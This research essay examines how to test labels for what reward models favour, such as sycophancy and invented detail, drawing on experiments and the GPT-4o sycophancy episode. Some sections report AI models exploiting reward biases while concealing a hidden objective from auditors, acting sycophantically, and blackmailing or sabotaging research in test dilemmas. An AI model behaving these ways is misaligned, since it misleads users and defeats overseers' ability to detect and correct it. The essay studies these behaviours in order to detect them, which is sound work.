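Some developers now build rewards from written principles. Suppose a company writes a constitution that discourages sycophancy, has a judge model score responses on each principle, and chooses the weights that best predict its annotators' preferences. If the weight on sycophancy is positive, a natural interpretation is that the annotators like sycophancy and that the reward now encourages it, against the company's stated wishes.

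The weight could mean that, but the company should first rule out some more mundane explanations. The judge may have scored how well a response *complies* with the principle, in which case a positive weight means the opposite of what it seems to. Or the judge may count all agreement as sycophancy.

A missing feature can also reverse the sign. Suppose annotators' preferences increase by 0.8 for each unit of warmth and decrease by 0.3 for each unit of sycophancy, and the two correlate .6. If the constitution has no principle about warmth, an ordinary linear regression gives sycophancy a weight of

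−0.3 + (0.8 × 0.6) = +0.18

The annotators dislike sycophancy, but they like warmth more, and without a separate warmth score in the regression, the sycophancy weight also picks up the effect of warmth. Adding a warmth score with a reliability of .5 brings the sycophancy weight to about zero, but its true value is −0.3. Only a perfect measure of warmth would recover that value.

The +0.18 weight is therefore wrong as a description of the annotators. But if the company uses these weights as its reward, a response with a higher sycophancy score and otherwise identical scores will receive more reward. The constitution's text doesn't change this, because the weights came from the annotators' choices.

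### Predictions that would separate sycophancy from its rivals

When a user's view is reversed, a reward for deference should switch to favoring the new view, whereas a reward for warmth, politeness or length should not. The simplest test is to edit the prompt and keep the responses the same. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model scores two replies that differ only in the city they name. The rewards in this example are invented.

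| What the user adds | "It's Canberra" | "It's Sydney" | Advantage of the correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| "I think it's Canberra" | 2.6 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| "I think it's Sydney" | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each comparison uses two replies to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the rewards cancels out. The two replies are the same in every row, so differences in their tone or length can't explain why the advantage falls from 3.0 to 1.2. Half of that change, 0.9, estimates how much a reply's reward rises when the user shares the view it expresses.

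The last row shows whether the reward favours agreement with errors. When the user is mistaken, the advantage of the correct reply falls from 2.1 to 1.2, so the reward gives some credit for agreeing with an error but still scores the correct reply higher. The label "prefers agreement to accuracy" would fit only if the number in that row were negative. If the advantage had stayed at 2.1 when the user was wrong and risen only when the user was right, the reward would favour confirming correct beliefs, which few people would call sycophancy.

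A reward model might also reward agreement with any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. Replacing "I think it's Sydney" with "My brother thinks it's Sydney, but I'm not sure" would test this. If the brother's opinion changes the reward as much as the user's does, the incentive is closer to suggestibility than to deference. ELEPHANT's third-person results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

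Warmth and agreement can vary together in replies that talk to the user, so these replies need a different design. A researcher could write four replies of equal length to someone who has described a risky plan for paying off debts: a warm and a cool endorsement, and a warm and a cool objection. If "warmth" is the right label for what the reward favors, the warm replies should score higher whichever side they take; if "sycophancy" is, the endorsements should score higher whether they are warm or cool. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of persuasive sycophantic replies with bare corrections doesn't isolate agreement in this way, because the two kinds of reply differ in much more than whose side they take.

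Praise needs a separate test because the capital-city experiment doesn't test it. The researcher could add the same compliment to the feedback on a strong poem and a weak one. If the reward rises equally for both, it favours praise whether or not the poem deserves it. If the reward rises only for the strong poem, it favours accurate feedback.

One reward model could easily pass the agreement test and fail the praise test, and another could do the reverse. "Agrees with users' factual errors" and "rewards undeserved praise" would then describe both models better than "sycophancy". "Sycophancy" would be justified as the name of one incentive if the two effects rose and fell together across many reward models, and if retraining that targeted only one of them moved the other in the same direction.

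## How do plausible but wrong labels pass, and how are they caught?

A wrong label can pass most of the tests described so far, and the harm it does depends on how it is wrong. If the label is too narrow, developers may fix one symptom and leave the rest. If it attributes to annotators something the reward model learned from another source, developers will correct data that didn't cause the problem.

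### Kinds of wrong label

The most common mistake is probably to name something that only accompanies the cause. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for this mistake in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the researchers had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns in the training data that were associated with a particular answer. GPT-4o then edited out each pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and the researchers measured whether the models' predictions changed.

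BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with it than without it. These counts may be too high, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. On film reviews, the researchers tested 13 words and phrases associated with positive or negative verdicts and did not confirm that the models relied on any of them. The models were presumably responding to the sentiment of the whole review, which the edits preserved.

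In Wang and colleagues' questions about made-up events, the label about quotations from officials was too narrow. They wrote a broader label by hand, covering any specific invented detail, before looking at the test prompts. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, a difference that corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 93% for a single pair. But the judge model preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. The rewriters had instructions not to turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse, so such a change shouldn't explain the result.

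Even the broader label may be too narrow. Every specific detail about an event that never happened is false, so these prompts can't distinguish a reward for invention from a reward for specific detail of any kind. Adding true details to some answers about real events, and false details to others, would distinguish the two.

The same search also produced a label that was too broad. On questions about politics, an early candidate was "Contains minor spelling or typographical errors", and adding such errors lowered the reward by 0.40. But a later variant, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. The first score probably reflected misspellings, which a rewriter would naturally add. A developer who saw only that score could reasonably have concluded that the reward model penalises careless typing. These figures come from batches of at most 32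 prompts, so their sizes are rough, but triple spacing was still among the candidates that reached the final test. The search found triple spacing partly by luck, because one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo.

Other labels are true only for some prompts. Lists raised the reward on how-to requests, for example, but on the broader mixture of prompts, bold text was the only one of seven kinds of formatting that did. Similarly, triple spaces had an effect on most, but not all, topics that call for conversational prose.

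Finally, a label can be right about what a reward model favors but wrong about where that preference came from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in reward models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama had given them to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pattern held more generally across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower.

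Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The answers were very short, so the effect on ordinary responses could be smaller. But a developer who took the high score for "Love" as evidence about the annotators might recruit different annotators when changing the base model would do more.

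Training two reward models from different base models on the same data is a good way to check where a preference comes from. If the preference appears in only one of them, the data alone can't explain it. If it appears in both, the data is a plausible source, but the preference could also come from the base models, which learn from much of the same text.

### How familiar names get in

Language models that write labels were trained on the papers that made "sycophancy" and "length bias" well known, so they are more likely to use those names. Wang and colleagues didn't tell their labelling model that it was looking for biases in a reward model, to avoid steering it towards the published ones. Ravuru and Srivastava hid the correct answers from the model that proposed their patterns.

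Researchers can also give a pattern a familiar name that the evidence doesn't support. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, and reported that it had recovered known reward-model biases. The strongest pattern in the safety section was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161, which they matched to earlier findings on sycophancy and rule-based rewards. But they tested no reward model in this part of the study, so the pattern describes the benchmark. Refusing is often the right answer to a safety question, so a preference for refusals need not be a bias. The match to sycophancy is also doubtful, because declining a request is close to the opposite of telling users what they want to hear.

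Wrong labels also pass when the people or models checking them see only the strongest examples. Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 1,000 responses, and each of those 40 contains an invented quotation. A labelling model calls the feature "invented detail", which also describes 40 other responses. The label fits every active response, so checking only those won't reveal the mistake. It is even correct for 96% of all 1,000 responses, because most contain no invented detail and don't activate the feature. The mistake becomes obvious only in a score that gives more weight to the 40 false alarms. For example, of the 80 responses that fit the label or activate the feature, only half do both.

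Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 common scores detect mistakes like this. They took correct labels for parts of neural networks and made them too broad by doubling the number of items each applied to, or too narrow by halving it. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Checking a label only against strongly activating examples never detected the doubling. Correlation detected almost every case when the examples were a random sample, but only about 60% when half of them came from the top of the feature's range. Five of the 18 scores passed every test.

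The extra items were random, but a real over-broad label tends to add related ones, as when "animals" is used in place of "dogs". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. Movva and colleagues' fidelity score is a correlation, so it should detect an over-broad label as long as the held-out pairs aren't mostly extreme ones.

Wrong labels can also pass by chance when many candidates are tested. Wang and colleagues considered 320 descriptions per topic, or 6,400 across 20 topics. If none of them affected the reward, a single test of each at the .05 level would still pass about 320 of the 6,400. Retesting the finalists on fresh prompts mostly solves this problem. Those prompts played no part in choosing the finalists, so a correction for multiple testing needs to cover only the finalists, not all 320 candidates for each topic.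 Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their tests on held-out data, and in one section of RewardBench 2 none of their 95 candidates survived.

### Biases planted on purpose

When researchers plant a bias, they can check a label against it. Wang and colleagues changed a reward model's scores to favour one of three features: openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects a reward. They recorded how often the first step of their search proposed the planted feature.

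It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. The feature's frequency in the sampled responses mattered more. The search did best when a good share of them had the feature and a good share didn't, and it can't propose a feature that none of them contains. Each result comes from only ten runs, so even ten successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

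This test covers only how labels are proposed, not the later steps meant to reject wrong ones. All three features are easy to describe and are well-known chatbot habits, so the labelling model could have suggested them from familiarity. Because the noise was random, it wasn't correlated with any other feature of the text. A harder test would reward only one of two features that usually occur together, such as lists and bold text, and check which one the search returns.

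### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a more ambitious test at Anthropic, on a language model rather than a reward model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of the biases.

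Two labels fit this training equally well. The model might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it had read that reward models favour. Only the second label implies that the model would also act more often on the five biases that the researchers never rewarded. After training it did, which supports that label.

Marks and colleagues also put news articles into the model's prompt, one of which announced a new bias. The model adopted the bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when the article attributed it to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. If the model had just become more suggestible, the attribution shouldn't have mattered.

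Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had to explain why it ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself and list other behaviours with the same cause. The poem behaviour was one of the five unrewarded biases. A correct report had to attribute it to reward-model biases and name more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these biases.

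| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in one dataset they received. Teams 1 and 2 found them using sparse autoencoder features. Team 3 prompted the model to continue a supposedly hidden scratchpad and noticed that the model kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study, but the team found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional name that the document-writing model had overused. The documents described the biases, so any team that had them could easily list the biases.

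Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and couldn't rule out that developers had trained the model directly to behave in these ways. That label would have described the behaviour correctly but got its source wrong. With the training data, the team could have ruled this out for the poems, because the data contained no examples of the model ending a poem that way.

The game is therefore good evidence that access to training data helps, but weak evidence that auditors can work out the right label from behaviour. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal its objective, which made Team 4's task harder than it would be with most natural incentives.

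Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. It also acted on biases they had held out of the reward, so the main finding doesn't depend on one company's model. Two questioning techniques that had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model almost never worked on the new one.

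Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that activates when the retrained model applies a bias, for instance when it recommends a film or quotes a country's population. Someone who read only transcripts of such cases might label the feature "exploits reward-model biases". In the original Llama, however, it responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text. Film recommendations aren't technical, so the first label may still be reasonable for the retrained model, but the example shows how much a label can depend on which texts the labeller reads. Nobody ran an auditing game with this model, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

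### Finding the topic without the bias

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on the released model. They ran it and the original Llama on ordinary web text, compared the scores each gave to every possible next token, and listed the tokens that retraining had boosted most often. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and "decimal" (for a bias towards writing numbers with a decimal place).

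This would give an auditor a useful topic to start from, but not a label. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth, and the planted bias penalises one particular construct in Kotlin code. Someone who saw only the word would more likely guess that reward models prefer Kotlin. "Hindi" corresponds to a penalty for English loanwords in Hindi responses. An auditor can't tell from the tokens what the feature is or whether it raises or lowers the reward.

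Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of biases in front of them when they matched tokens to biases, and some matches are loose. For example, they matched "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that maths can be difficult. Matching the same tokens to 52 decoy biases would show how many such matches to expect by chance.

### From planted incentives to natural ones

Success with planted incentives probably carries over only partly to natural ones. According to Kocher and colleagues, Minder and colleagues argue that models trained on a single narrow topic are unrealistically easy to diagnose, and that mixing in unrelated text makes the task more realistic. Diff Mining still outperformed Minder and colleagues' method when unrelated text outnumbered relevant text two to one. This is encouraging, but natural incentives differ from planted ones in other ways too. They may come from thousands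 of votes that each lean slightly in one direction, and no document in the training data describes them.

Some preferences may also have no single correct description. The chocolate bias was first written as a sentence, so a label can match it exactly. But a reward model's preference for specific detail may depend on the topic, the length of the answer and how confident it sounds, and several short labels could each describe part of it.

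A tool that misses a strong planted incentive, such as a preference for lists, is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. Success on the same test is weaker evidence, because strong planted incentives are easier to find.

### Placebos, rivals and blind labelling

For natural incentives, researchers need another way to estimate how often a wrong label would pass. One option is to run the whole labelling procedure on something that should have no meaningful labels.

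In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on normal language models and on versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe the features, then measured how well the descriptions could be used to recognise where each feature was active. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as those of the trained models' features.

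The descriptions may have been accurate, because the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes such features easy to describe. But a high score doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trial results, used a different placebo, replacing the autoencoder's learned features with random directions while keeping the trained model. On the standard test, 46% of the real features passed, compared with 20% of the random directions. On a harder test, the figures were 25% and 4%. A real feature was about twice as likely as a random direction to pass the standard test and about six times as likely to pass the harder one. Without the random directions, the standard test's higher pass rate would probably have seemed the stronger result.

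A placebo control should match what it is compared with in every respect except the one the label describes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group of features with random groups of the same size from the same layers of the model. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases serve as the same kind of control for edited text.

For reward labels, researchers could shuffle the record of which response won each comparison, train a new reward model on the shuffled data and run the same labelling tool on it. If the tool accepts 20 labels for the real reward model and eight for the shuffled one, some of the 20 are probably false alarms or preferences that came from the base model. Christian and colleagues' results make preferences from the base model a serious possibility, so it would be worth checking whether the same labels appear in both lists.

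A placebo gives an error rate for the procedure but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. A competing explanation is more useful for checking an individual label. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that tests several explanations of one feature on the model and refines them based on the results, because explanations written in a single pass often aren't checked this way. To apply the idea to a reward, a second labeller could read the same examples and write the best explanation that differs from the first. The team would then collect prompts for which the two explanations lead to different predictions, like the on-topic questions about sustainability.

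The rival label has to be plausible. "Prefers invented quotations" will easily beat "prefers answers about sport" but might not beat "prefers specific detail".

Both labels then need to be tested on fresh prompts. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping the data used to write a description separate from the data used to score it, because a label can otherwise fit chance features of the examples that suggested it. Some of the fresh prompts should also cover other topics, since new how-to requests alone would not have shown that the preference for lists was limited to how-to requests.

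Blinding is easy to add. Whoever writes the label shouldn't know which bias the team expects, and whoever decides which responses fit the label shouldn't see the rewards. Blinding can't remove what a labelling model has already learned about published biases. To test how much the tool depends on that, a team could plant a preference that nobody has written about, such as one for answers that mention rivers, and see whether the tool finds it as readily as a preference for lists.

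## Does the label predict what training does to a model?

Developers care about a reward mainly for its effect on the model they train with it. Even a correct label can mispredict that effect. The model may hardly ever produce the rewarded feature, or it may instead learn something that accompanies the feature. It may also learn something narrower than the label suggests.

### From reward to behaviour

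Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training would do if it optimised the standard objective perfectly. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, their result amounts to

new odds = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) with the behaviour) / (average of e^(r/β) without it)

Both averages cover the starting model's responses to one prompt. As before, r is the reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model.

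Suppose a behaviour adds 0.8 to the reward, responses with and without it are otherwise alike, and β is 0.4. Training then multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4:

| Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 98% | 99.7% |

The label is equally true in every row, but the rate rises by 38 points in one row and by less than 2 in two others. Real training also has trouble with rare behaviours, because it can only reinforce responses that the model writes. At a rate of 0.01%, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 sampled responses contain no example. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) warn that a model almost certainly can't learn a behaviour this way if it is too rare beforehand, at least without losing other abilities. To plant traits such as bringing goblins into answers, they first added examples at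 an earlier stage of training.

The formula also doesn't hold other features fixed, as the definition of an incentive does. Take the invented reward that adds 1.0 for each unit of agreement and subtracts 0.4 for each unit of praise, where the two features correlate .6. If both are normally distributed and β is 1, training changes average praise by

(0.6 × 1.0) − 0.4 = +0.2 standard deviations

"Penalises praise" is the right label for this reward, and training on it produces a model that praises users more.

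The effect of training also depends on how hard developers optimise. Suppose corrections of a user's error always score 1, while sycophantic replies score 0 except for one in 100 that scores 6. With β at 5, training cuts the odds of a sycophantic reply by 16%. With β at 1, it raises them by 85%, because harder optimisation gives the rare high scores more weight. A comparison of mean rewards would predict a fall in both cases.

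Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler prediction, based on means, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling chose sycophantic replies more often as N grew, and on the rest it chose them less often. The label "rewards agreement with errors" would therefore predict the wrong direction for most prompts. However, best-of-N only selects among replies the model already produces, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from training.

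### Retraining the reward model

Some researchers have acted on a label by changing the data it describes. Movva and colleagues, for example, reversed the 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes most strongly tied to their anti-refusal feature, which raised a reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%.

This is good evidence that the feature picked out harmful votes, but weaker evidence that people voted that way because they dislike refusals. Where an unsafe answer beat a refusal, reversing the vote corrects for both a dislike of refusals and a liking for unsafe content. Movva and colleagues have some evidence that the two are distinct. Arena voters also favoured sexual content, and that preference did not change when the researchers removed every pair in which either response refused.

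He and colleagues derived six labels, such as "verbosity padding" and "assertive decisiveness", from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They then had GPT-4o add these features to rejected responses, so that retraining would teach a reward model to prefer the better response even when the worse one had the features. As a control, they retrained on an equal amount of general preference data. The table compares the results on two benchmarks of reward-model bias, where higher scores are better.

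| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | General data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Targeted data did better every time, but general data alone produced 4.6 of FsfairX's 7.6-point gain on RewardHackBench. For Skywork, the advantage of targeting was under half a point, and the model's score on the benchmark's sycophancy category fell from 79.5 to 77.1. The control rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but not how the data was made, because practice at rejecting GPT-4o's rewrites might help regardless of what the rewrites add. A third reward model, trained on rewrites based on deliberately wrong labels, would show how much the six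 labels contributed.

Both studies, like the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, measure reward models, so none of them shows what a language model trained on the corrected reward would do. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for rubrics, writing that it "remains unclear" how reliably developers can improve a model by editing a rubric to remove an unwanted preference. They recommend training a model against the edited rubric, then checking the targeted behaviour and looking for new faults.

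### Training the language model

Bhalla and colleagues come closest to that test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Before training, they used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of related features in the responses and measured which groups appeared more in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They predicted that these groups would become more common after training.

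Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variance in how much each group changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to one kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, they accounted for 58%. But the test prompts came from the same dataset, and the calculation, like the AUC scores for preference prediction, uses the features' values and not their names.

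Separate tests of the named behaviours support the labels more directly. Reading the data suggested that it taught compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. Four narrower behaviours also increased, including sycophancy towards people with speculative physics ideas and adding web links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics. The researchers selected these results as some of their most striking, so the results don't show how often such labels predict correctly.

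The physics result illustrates why a label should state where it applies. The model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before DPO, and its score changed only slightly. A developer told "this data rewards sycophancy" would have expected a broad increase, whereas "rewards sycophancy about physics" predicted what happened.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning particular kinds of formatting. They targeted bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time, and each time counted all five in the model's answers. Many of the interventions also reduced the four kinds they didn't target. A team that targeted and counted only bold text might have concluded that it had found a separate incentive for bold. The full results suggest that several of the tools acted on a general preference for formatting. Tools based on sparse autoencoder features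 were more specific, but they reduced formatting less overall.

### Learning the test

A model can also learn a narrower lesson than its developers intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the misbehaviour rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example responses also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning.

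However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Labelling this training "teaches ethical behaviour" would be misleading, since "teaches the model to resist this kind of temptation" fits both results better. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, improved test results by a similar amount and gave the best overall result on an audit. These experiments mostly used example responses instead of a reward, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

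Anthropic also considered whether a faulty reward had caused the blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, its shorter account, describes running a scaled-down version of the later training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly, whereas a reward for blackmail should have raised it. Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came largely from the model's original training on text, and that later training failed to discourage it. The scaled-down run focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about rewards for other skills, such as coding. Still, a trained model can do something that no reward encouraged, so it is risky to infer from a model's behaviour what its training rewarded.

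### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a reward blamed for sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts about the episode, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

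The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

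The evidence that the model changed is strong, although neither post reports how often it was sycophantic before or after the change. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response.

It is less clear that "sycophancy" correctly names the incentive. OpenAI lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Encouraging an angry user may be a way to please them, but a reward for emotional intensity could produce some of the same replies. A reward for whatever earns a quick thumbs-up could produce all the listed behaviours, and would also encourage replies that aren't sycophantic, such as good jokes.

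OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with two different incentives. The thumbs signal may have rewarded sycophancy directly, or the update may have diluted an existing penalty for it. Removing the thumbs signal would be a natural fix in the first case, while strengthening the main reward might be enough in the second. Withdrawing the update doesn't show which explanation is right, because it reversed every change at once. OpenAI could test them by retraining the model with one change left out at a time and scoring matched pairs of replies with the old and new rewards. Neither post reports such a comparison. The published evidence supports the claim that the update made the model more sycophantic and that user ratings probably contributed, but it is still a hypothesis that the thumbs signal rewards sycophancy.

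### What success and failure are worth

If acting on a label changes the trained model as the label predicts, the label becomes more credible, but how much more depends on how often a wrong label would have produced the same change. If an intervention works 60% of the time when the label is right and 20% when it is wrong, a success triples the odds that the label is right. If wrong labels instead succeed 50% of the time, perhaps because the intervention affects many related features, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Researchers can find out which situation applies by measuring the rival behaviours, as Bhalla and colleagues did with formatting.

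A failure in the first case would halve the odds, so a label that started at even odds would still have a one-in-three chance of being right. Interventions often fail for reasons unrelated to the label. Bhalla and colleagues knew the correct labels for the traits they had planted, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, yet removing individual words from the training data worked less well on these broad traits than other methods. They also tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often by steering activations towards refusal. This did poorly on the chosen responses and better on the rejected ones, even though the label was the same.

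Other parts of training can also undo a correct fix. The researchers' best interventions reliably reduced only one of the four narrow behaviours that DPO had increased, the invented links. They filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, but the model still wrote more of it after DPO. An earlier training stage contained many more similar examples, and the researchers suspect that related preference data strengthened what the model had already learned from them.

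Their attempt to reduce general sycophancy failed. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, but even a very large penalty didn't push it lower, and the model's accuracy on other tasks began to fall. The method can work, since it made a model markedly more playful. But Bhalla and colleagues had found few clearly sycophantic responses outside the physics examples, which would leave the penalty with little to act on. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether "sycophancy" was the right label for the behaviour, and stronger evidence about whether this dataset could change it.
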